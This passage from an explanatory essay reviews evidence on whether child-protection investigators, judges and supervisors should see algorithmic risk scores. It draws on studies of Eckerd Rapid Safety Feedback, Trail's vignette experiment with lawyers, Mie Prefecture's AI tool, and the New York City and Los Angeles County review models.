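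Several results fit this pattern, though none is conclusive. The Douglas trial found its small effect among high-risk referrals, and the two decisions that changed in the transcripts followed scores of 16 and 20. In the unnamed county, the clearest jump came where orange turned to red. In Allegheny County, the change in screening lasted longest among the highest scores, partly because of the default. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a similar pattern in a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors who saw the score decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Because those supervisors could act on the score directly, the results don't show how much influence would get past a firewall,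 but they suggest that averages alone would miss where a score matters most.

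## What happens when investigators and judges do see a risk score

Hiding a risk score protects families only if investigators would decide differently after seeing it. In many places, investigators do see some measure of risk, either from a form they complete or from a statistical tool that flags families during the investigation. Studies of these places, and an experiment with lawyers and judges, suggest that seeing a score can change decisions. They provide much less evidence on whether the decisions get better or worse.

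### Forms that investigators fill in themselves

More than 30 US states have adopted Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms for child protection workers that was meant to make decisions depend less on which worker a family gets. For the risk assessment, the investigator answers a fixed list of questions about the family. Some answers are on record, such as the child's age or earlier abuse, while others depend on the investigator's judgment. The answers add up to one risk level for future neglect and another for future abuse, and the family gets the higher of the two. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes a version whose levels are low, medium, high and intensive. The investigator can override the result for certain reasons, such as a very serious incident.

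The AFST computes its score from government records before anyone visits the family, so the county can hide the score from investigators. An investigator's own answers produce the SDM risk level, so no agency can hide it from her. She has usually met the family before she gets the result, so it comes too late to influence her first visit, but it may still affect whether she opens a case.

Her opinion can also influence the form. If the Novaks' investigator already distrusts the mother, she may give the harsher answer wherever a question depends on judgment, and the resulting high risk level will seem to confirm her view. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena et al., 2022) examined an older form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, using 2,000 cases in which researchers had separately coded the caseworkers' notes. In 31.5 percent of the cases where the notes described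 an unsafe home, the same caseworkers had recorded no such risk on the form. The caseworker's rating of the parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of overall risk. Resentment of a third investigation could therefore make a mother look more dangerous on paper.

States have different rules for cases where the investigator disagrees with the form's result. Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The Goldilocks Problem*, compared two states and argued that the form comes with very little guidance on reconciling its result with a worker's judgment. Kentucky has staff weigh the risk level together with the safety assessment, the findings and their own expertise. They may open a low-risk case if a threat to the child remains, or close a very high-risk one if the family has made significant progress (Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, *C2.12 Structured Decision Making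 Safety and Risk Assessments*). Because the risk level partly restates the investigator's own judgment, experience with these forms is weak evidence of how she would respond to a score computed without her input.

### Automatic scores used only during investigations

Some agencies have done the reverse of Allegheny County and used an automatic score during investigations but not to choose which families to investigate. The score therefore can't have changed their findings by changing which families were investigated. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties that used such tools between 2016 and 2019. The counties were in Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, New Hampshire, New York and Oklahoma.

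In 116 of the counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance of a further maltreatment finding within 12 months and flags a child when that chance is above 50 percent. Typically, the caseworker then reviews the evidence in more depth and a supervisor reviews the file independently. The other five, all large New York counties, used different tools.

Eiermann treated every investigation after a county adopted its tool as exposed to a score, though he did not know which investigators had looked at one. He got the adoption dates from official documents, news reports and requests to state governments. He compared investigations in the year after adoption with those in the year before, about a million in all. He matched children of similar age from the same county who had the same race, sex, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment. His models also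 adjusted for local poverty, agency funding, workload and gradual trends.

After the risk score was adopted, the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4 percent of the 2019 national share of 19.5 percent. But confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest predicted risk, and fell by 1.3 points in the second-lowest tenth.

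This pattern would appear if the score swayed investigators, but also if a flag made them look again and they found more. Eiermann could not tell whether the decisions had become more accurate. He also couldn't obtain the tools' actual scores, so he estimated each child's risk with his own model, and the tools may never have flagged some of the children in his top group.

The average effect is less certain than it looks. The estimate for all children together is a fall of 0.8 points, but the estimates for the ten risk groups average out to a rise of about 0.3 points. The two figures should be close, because each group should hold a tenth of the children. Eiermann matched children separately within each group, which may explain some of the difference. The contrast in effects between high-risk and low-risk children is more believable, and it resembles the pattern at screening in Allegheny County,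 where the score mattered most at the top of the scale.

Eiermann also concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children, with no clear change among white children. His own checks cast doubt on this. In one, he used only months 3 to 10 after adoption and the same months a year earlier. In another, he pretended that each county had adopted its tool a year early, which should have shown no effect. The table gives the change in confirmed maltreatment in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

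| Children | Main comparison | Months 3 to 10 | Pretend adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2* |
| White | −0.5* | +1.0 | −0.3* |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.0* | +0.5* |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

In the main comparison, the difference between white and Black children is small enough that it could be due to chance. In the second column, the fall among Black children disappears. The rise among white children in that column is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 0.8 points, and may be a misprint for a fall. In the last column, confirmations among Hispanic children change by as much as in the main comparison, even though there was no tool at the time. The tools may have narrowed racial gaps in findings, but these results don't establish that they did.

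Eiermann cites an estimate by E. Jason Baron, Joseph Doyle and colleagues that investigators' decisions account for 81 percent of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care placements, and screening decisions for 19 percent. If so, a score that changed investigators' decisions could narrow or widen the disparity more than one used only by hotline screeners.

The tools' main purpose was to prevent further maltreatment, and there is no sign that they did. After the tools were adopted, children were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within 12 months of an earlier investigation. The pretend adoption date gives the same figure, so the tools probably didn't cause the increase. Eiermann did not examine removals because states report them unevenly in the national data.

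In *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process*, Parker and colleagues (2022) studied severe maltreatment in one state where reviewers checked investigators' work on high-risk cases and coached the investigators when necessary. They compared children whose cases got this extra attention with those whose cases were handled as usual, without random assignment. The odds of severe repeat maltreatment were 1.05 times as high with the extra attention, so it had no visible benefit.

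In both studies, an investigator whose case the tool flags gets a warning about the family, but she may also get a second person to review the case, a coach and a reason to make another visit. Neither study can separate the effect of the warning, which a firewall would remove, from the effect of the added help.

### Lawyers and judges given a score

An experiment can isolate the effect of the score itself. Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, recruited about 250 people with experience in child welfare or juvenile law. Most were practicing attorneys, including 74 in private practice, 53 who worked for children's court advocates and 19 who represented child protection agencies. Thirteen were law students and ten were judges.

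All participants read two short case descriptions and answered as if they were the judge. The first described possible neglect, including medical neglect, of ten-year-old Jonas, and the second described possible neglect of five-year-old Carlos. Both came from real Texas cases in which the parties had disagreed about removal. Participants used a six-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" to rate how likely they were to take the child into state custody, to place him in a foster home and to leave him with his mother.

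Participants then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score, were told the algorithm was 90 percent accurate, and answered the same questions again. The table compares the second answers of participants who saw a medium or high score with those of participants who saw a low one. The differences are in points on the scale, adjusted for participants' first answers.

| Decision | Jonas, medium | Jonas, high | Carlos, medium | Carlos, high |
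|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Place in a foster home | +0.17* | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Leave with mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

Only the figure with an asterisk could easily be due to chance. Seeing a high score rather than a low one moved the average answer by 0.6 to 0.9 points, less than one step on the scale, and a participant's first answer was still the best predictor of the second. That shift could change a close decision, but Trail does not report how many people went from opposing removal to supporting it. Participants' confidence in their answers barely changed.

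Everybody saw a score and the low-score group served as the baseline, so the comparison doesn't support Trail's inference that even a medium score pushes lawyers towards removal. The results would look the same if the medium score had no effect and the low score made lawyers less willing to remove the child. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and the experiment doesn't rule out that lawyers did the same.

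The claim of 90 percent accuracy probably increased the effect. Trail acknowledges that none of the child welfare models he discusses is that accurate. In the AFST developers' test, most of the children with the highest scores did not enter foster care within two years. A judge who learned this might give a high score much less weight.

### What a vignette leaves out

The experiment is good evidence that a risk score can change a legal professional's answer to a written question. But it included only ten judges, too few to show whether judges respond differently from lawyers, and it didn't test investigators. The second round of questions began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which may have suggested to participants that they should revise their answers. Trail had also chosen disputed cases, where people can most easily change their minds.

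In a real hearing, the parents' lawyer can challenge the score, witnesses testify, and the judge knows that the order will take effect. These conditions might weaken the score's influence, but hearing the same case many times, as a judge may, might strengthen it. Trail worries that a score seen at the first hearing could still affect a much later decision about returning the child home. He cites experiments by Rachlinski and colleagues in which judges setting damages and criminal sentences showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen.

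The vignettes' most important limitation for assessing the firewall is that they leave out the search for facts. Every participant reads the same facts, but the Novaks' investigator has to find them, and knowing the score might change what she looks for. Participants reading about Jonas, for example, can't choose whether to ring his doctor. They also formed a view before they saw the score, whereas an investigator without a firewall could know it before she knocked on the door. For both reasons, the effect on an investigation could be larger than any effect in the table.

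### No field experiment with investigators

No published field experiment appears to have randomized whether the investigators who visit families see a risk score. The Larimer County trial in *Better Together?* did randomize access to a score, but among the staff who decide which referrals to investigate.

The randomized evaluation in Northampton County found a rise in foster care placements among the highest-risk children. This is the best field evidence that seeing a score can change what happens to a family after screening. But supervisors received the score there, so the result can't show how an investigator would react to the score alone.

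A trial with investigators would have to be large to detect a change in foster care entries. In the county that *Better Together?* studied, 3 percent of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 percent, researchers would need roughly 5,300 children in each group, and more if they randomized whole offices. Case openings and confirmed allegations are more common, so a smaller trial could detect a change in those.

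A field test of an AI tool began in Mie Prefecture, Japan, in July 2019. Staff entered details of a new case on a tablet, even during a visit, and the tool estimated how severe the abuse was and how likely it was to recur. AIST, the national research institute that built the tool, thought this would help inexperienced staff, since about 40 percent of child welfare officers had worked in the job for less than three years. AIST's page *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021) describes the test but mentions no control group.

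A death in the same prefecture shows that people can overestimate a score's influence. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, and police later arrested her mother. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had earlier decided against taking the girl into temporary custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". But Mie Prefecture's official review, *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024), found that staff had hardly used the AI result. The result normally arrived a day late, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or supervisor had looked at it on the day.

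None of the mistakes that the review found involved a score. Staff spoke to the mother first, at the front door, and did not inspect the places where she said the girl had hurt herself. On the prefecture's own risk form, they answered "no" to questions they hadn't checked. Mie Prefecture's reviewers thought staff assumed all was well because the mother made a much better impression than they had expected from her history. A firewall would not have prevented any of this, and a high score, seen in time, might have made somebody check. But the tool displayed how often staff had taken children into custody in similar past cases, so it might also have repeated their earlier mistakes.

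The national government later planned its own tool to help child welfare centers decide on removals. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported that the child welfare authority had postponed it after tests found it wrong in about 60 percent of cases. The tests measured accuracy and not the tool's effect on staff, but an unreliable score does more harm when staff trust it more.

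### Protection from error or loss of information

If scores sway determinations, hiding a score protects a family when the score is wrong but deprives the investigator of a useful warning when it is right.

The best evidence that a score could alert investigators to risks they had missed comes from Denmark, where caseworkers don't use such models. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) built a model on past referrals and looked for probable mistakes, which they defined as referrals where the agency did nothing during the four-month investigation but stepped in shortly afterwards. These made up 15.2 percent of the referrals that had ended without help or removal, and more than 60 percent of these probable mistakes were in the top fifth for predicted risk.

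That means 152 probable mistakes per thousand such referrals, at least 91 of them in the top fifth. The families the agency left alone were presumably no riskier than average, so at most about 200 of the thousand should have been in the top fifth. If so, the agency soon stepped in for at least 45 percent of the high-risk families it had left alone. A second look at those families would probably have been worthwhile. But some families' circumstances will have changed after the investigation, and families well known to the agency are more likely to come to its attention again. The study also can't show that caseworkers would have used the scores well.

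A risk score may tell an investigator little that is new, because it comes largely from the file she has already read. Suppose that after reading the Novaks' file she puts the chance of a serious problem at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. She then learns of a high score that, if it were independent evidence, would double the odds to 2 to 3, a chance of 40 percent. If she weighed the file correctly, her estimate should stay at 25 percent, because moving to 40 would count the same facts twice. Rosholm and colleagues found that their model improved little when they gave it far more data than caseworkers may consult. A score therefore helps mainly by weighing known facts better than a busy person does, and an agency can get much of that benefit by comparing the score with the investigator's conclusion after she has recorded it.

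Trail objects to secrecy on legal grounds, arguing that a score that helped to start a case is evidence, like a parent's criminal record, and that lawyers have a professional duty to ask for it. His argument better supports letting the parents' lawyer examine the score than having a judge rely on it. The Novaks' score can't prove that Adam went hungry, but their lawyer might discover that a software fault had inflated it.

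The evidence weakly favors hiding the score while the investigator gathers facts. The experiment with lawyers and the Northampton results both suggest that people who see a score act on it. No study has yet found that children are safer when investigators see the score, and the two evaluations that looked for a drop in repeat maltreatment did not find one. No one has shown that seeing the score causes investigators to make more errors, either. That would require comparing their decisions with an independent record of what happened to the children.

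## Scores given to supervisors and reviewers in New York City and Los Angeles County

New York City and Los Angeles County both score families after the hotline screens them in, and use the results to choose which investigations get extra review. In principle, this could catch an investigator's mistakes without showing her a prediction. But the person reviewing her work can also tell her to investigate further, so a score she never sees may still change what she finds. New York gives the score to neither investigators nor reviewers. Los Angeles replaced the number with a label, which investigators could see in 2022.

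### New York City's list for reviewers

New York's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used its predictive model since May 2018. City law requires agencies to describe such tools every year, and the fullest official account is the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates the chance that each child will be the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The investigation gets the score of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of the agency's roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6 percent, and picks those with the highest scores.

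ACS calls the predicted outcome "severe harm", but it can include physical abuse that caused no severe injury, and it excludes neglect, however serious. ACS itself also decides whether the outcome has occurred. Allegheny County's model predicts removals, which at least require a judge's approval.

According to the city's disclosure, reviewers look for gaps in routine, required documentation or practice. If they find any, they speak with the field office and follow up until staff have dealt with them. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which draws on an internal audit of the model, describes a stronger intervention in which a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman said these steps can include interviewing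 relatives and other people who know the family, making referrals to services, and consulting lawyers or clinical experts.

The Markup reported that ACS does not tell caseworkers, families or their attorneys when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing her organization receives from the agency in court cases suggests that it uses such a tool.

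Staff can partly infer the scores that are kept from them. Because the unit picks the investigations with the highest scores, a reviewer knows that every case on her list scored near the top. An investigator who knows how the unit chooses cases can infer the same when the unit calls about one of hers, unless it also reviews cases for other reasons.

Most of the reporting describes an older version of the model, which ACS trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. That version used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and the length of calls about the child. In 2025 the agency retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation does not list the new version's predictors, so it is unclear whether neighborhood is still one of them.

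The retraining also risks self-fulfilling predictions, because the new data include families the old version had selected for review. Reviews cover only a small share of investigations, which limits the problem, but they are concentrated among the families with the highest scores.

Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* criticizes ACS for running six algorithms with very little public oversight. ACS replies that they only prioritize cases for its staff to review. One of the six forecasts caseloads, and another helps allocate 100 housing vouchers. The one most similar to the review model dates from February 2025 and ranks families who have been receiving prevention services for about 100 days. Senior staff use the ranking to decide which families' planning conferences an ACS specialist should attend. The city says in its disclosure that specialists and service providers will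 get "actionable information" from this model, but does not specify whether that includes the family's score.

### Los Angeles County's label

*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that the county introduced in three regional offices in August 2021. The model runs overnight on newly opened investigations and predicts removal within 24 months. Investigations in the top tenth of scores that involve a child aged ten or younger get the label "Enhanced Support". Other investigations get no label, and staff don't see numeric scores.

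The county first called the label "complex risk" but renamed it after advisers asked for a name that reflected less badly on families. Anyone who knows the rule for assigning the label can still tell that the score is in the top tenth.

In 2022 everyone working on an investigation, including the social worker who visited the family, could see the label but not the exact score. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues explain that supervisors and workers needed to share the information to plan the extra support together. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), an addendum to the earlier report, states that by 2026 the label appeared in a supervision tool that front-line workers could not open. The addendum does not mention whether supervisors may tell workers about the label. Workers would probably find out anyway, because they carry out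 much of the extra support.

The county let supervisors choose among several options instead of following a fixed procedure. They could assemble a team, arrange services early, or consult a senior manager at the start of the investigation. They could also review the family's records with the investigator, ideally before her first visit. This last option is almost the opposite of Allegheny County's approach, because the investigator would meet the family having just discussed the reasons for concern. Supervisors, who can see the label, also approve the final finding.

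Kalisher and Abendroth surveyed and interviewed staff during the first months of the pilot for *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (2022). Staff in two of the three offices reported changes in how labeled investigations were supervised. Two investigators described more reminders, consultations and oversight, while a third noticed no difference. Some investigators felt that their other families had to wait while they worked on a labeled case. One staff member, quoted in Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), complained of "being asked about the referral 2 times per week" because of the label.

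### From a flag to a finding

Suppose the Novaks lived in New York. The investigator makes her first visit without a score, and on day 10 the model ranks the family near the top for risk. A reviewer reads the file, notices that nobody has spoken to the children's doctor, and asks the investigator to call the doctor and the grandmother.

The doctor might report that Adam has lost weight since spring. Or he might report that Adam is growing normally, and the grandmother might say that she cooks for the children most evenings. Either way, the investigator has evidence she would not otherwise have had, which could properly change her finding. This influence is indirect and requires no bias. But she may also infer from the reviewer's call that somebody thinks the family is dangerous, and take the empty fridge more seriously than she did when she saw it. Allegheny's firewall is meant to prevent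 much the same harm.

The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | New York City | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags an open investigation | Documented | Documented |
| Someone checks or directs the investigator's work | Documented | Documented, but not in every office |
| She gathers more information | ACS confirms that reviewers may ask for it | A preliminary analysis found more contacts |
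| She learns or infers that the family is high-risk | Plausible | Documented for 2022, when she could see the label |
| Her finding changes | Not studied | No clear difference on average |

Extra checking can produce unequal findings even if every investigator is fair. Suppose two groups of 100 families each include 20 with problems serious enough to confirm. Investigators find half of these problems without a reviewer and 80 percent with one. If only the second group's cases get a reviewer, investigators would confirm maltreatment in ten families in the first group and 16 in the second, although the groups are equally troubled. The six additional findings would be correct, but six similar families in the first group would have no finding on their records.

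ACS has not studied whether its reviews affect outcomes such as removals. Kaufman told The Markup that designing an experiment to test this is not feasible. Randomly denying reviews to the families with the highest scores would be hard to defend. But because the unit can review only about 3,000 investigations, the agency could compare investigations just above the cut-off for review with those just below it, as researchers did in Allegheny County. This would not deny anyone a review they would otherwise have had.

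### What happened to flagged families in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles County, the model also scored families in offices that didn't show staff the results, which provided a useful comparison group. In the first year, Los Angeles County DCFS compared flagged children in the three pilot offices with flagged children elsewhere. Investigators confirmed maltreatment for 30.1 percent of those in the pilot offices and 31.3 percent of the others. Among children without an open case, the agency opened one for 29.0 percent in the pilot offices and 30.1 percent elsewhere. After the investigation, 21.0 and 23.3 percent, respectively, entered foster care. The foster care difference is borderline and may not be due to chance, but the others easily could be.

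The county had worried that the label would lead to more removals, but these figures show no sign of that. They don't rule out an effect on findings. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the label could have lowered the confirmation rate by 4 percentage points or raised it by more than 1. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the offices before the pilot.

In the pilot offices, the agency opened new cases for a larger share of flagged white children than it did elsewhere (49 percent versus 35 percent), but for a smaller share of flagged Hispanic children (28 percent versus 34 percent). The county made 12 comparisons of this kind, so chance could have produced one or two such results.

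During the first 11 months, flagged children were reported again in 17.7 percent of cases in the pilot offices and 22.2 percent elsewhere, while the rates for other children hardly differed. A later evaluation, summarized by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues in 2026, found that the rate of deaths and near-deaths in the months after flagged investigations was 23 percent lower in the pilot offices. Their preliminary analysis also found that investigators in those offices had more contacts with families and consulted more people who knew them.

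This is the best evidence so far that flagging families during an investigation can protect children, while the two evaluations of Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback and similar tools found no such benefit. It is not conclusive, because the county did not choose the pilot offices at random, and researchers who helped build the model also worked on the analysis. Deaths and near-deaths are also rare, and the summary gives no counts. Even if the benefit is real, it may come from the extra supervision, which an agency could provide without telling the investigator why.

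In September 2024, Los Angeles County announced that it would adopt the model permanently. *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, from the county's DCFS, also reported no increase in racial disparities in the pilot offices. The last regional office was due to start using the model in late summer 2026, which would leave no offices without it for comparison.

### A low-risk flag that investigators discuss

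Since July 2025, some Los Angeles offices have also used the model to find investigations they might safely drop. To qualify, a family must score in the bottom half, and the hotline must have allowed five days for the first visit. A family does not qualify if the allegations include physical or sexual abuse, or if it has a history of confirmed maltreatment. Between July and December 2025, the model flagged 378 (19 percent) of the 2,005 investigations in the first three offices.

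Investigators gather information about the family for these reviews and meet with supervisors, and the group decides by consensus whether to continue the investigation. In the Torrance office, the worker who prepared the review also conducts the investigation if it continues, so she may visit the home knowing that the model rated the family low-risk. In the other two offices, the assigned worker gets notes from the meeting.

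The flag could falsely reassure staff. Staff in all three offices told Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues that it sometimes appeared on neglect reports that clearly needed investigation, typically because the family had little history with the agency. They caught these reports by reading the hotline's account of the call. The nurse's report might have received such a flag if the Novaks had just moved to the county, since the model uses only the county's own records. The reviews also bring back the selection effect that Los Angeles had avoided by keeping the model away from the hotline, because staff now use the score to help decide which investigations go ahead.

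### More care or more surveillance

New York's reviewers can read only 6 percent of investigations, so they need a way to choose which ones. They previously relied on criteria such as a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. The agency's audit found that the model predicted past harm more accurately than those criteria. In Los Angeles, the case for extra review includes a county commission's 2014 finding that the least experienced workers often handled complicated emergencies. In the advocacy paper *Recognize*, Rau Brodsky (2026) argues that warning signs often exist before a tragedy but are scattered across records that nobody has put together.

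Data from Los Angeles give this argument some support. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues looked back at 19 children who died by homicide after an earlier investigation. The model would have flagged ten of them before they died, compared with about 10 percent of children who did not die. Flagging the same share of investigations at random would have reached about two of the 19. The numbers are small, and a flag might not have saved any of the ten children.

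But most of the families New York flags will never have the outcome the model predicts. The audit acknowledged that the model's predictions are "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. A review may still be worthwhile if it takes little effort and prevents something terrible, but it also burdens the family. The Novaks' neighbors and the children's school may receive more calls, and the children's mother may spend longer worrying that she will lose them.

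That burden may also fall unequally. The audit found that some of the model's variables, such as geography, could act as partial proxies for race. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the tool can put families under more scrutiny without proper justification and oversight. ACS responds that staff make every decision about interventions and that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly across racial groups. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because extra scrutiny is a burden even if staff make every later decision.

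A family also can't contest a flag it doesn't know about. The Novaks' lawyer could challenge the doctor's evidence in court, but couldn't challenge the agency's reason for requesting it or find out whether a database error had put the family on the reviewers' list. ACS could tell families and lawyers about a flag after the investigator has recorded her finding. They could then look for errors, and the disclosure wouldn't influence her judgment.

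### What federal guidance says about access

The main federal document on the subject is *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees federal child welfare funding. The brief promotes "opportunities" for predictive models to support more accurate and consistent decisions. According to Rau Brodsky's summary, it emphasizes that models should support professional judgment without replacing it, and it recognizes concerns about bias and transparency. The summary mentions no rule or recommendation on whether investigators, supervisors, courts or families may see a score.

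ACF has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive models. According to Rau Brodsky, one of the benefits the brief describes is better supervisory oversight. To get that benefit, an agency would have to give supervisors either the scores or a list of cases based on them.
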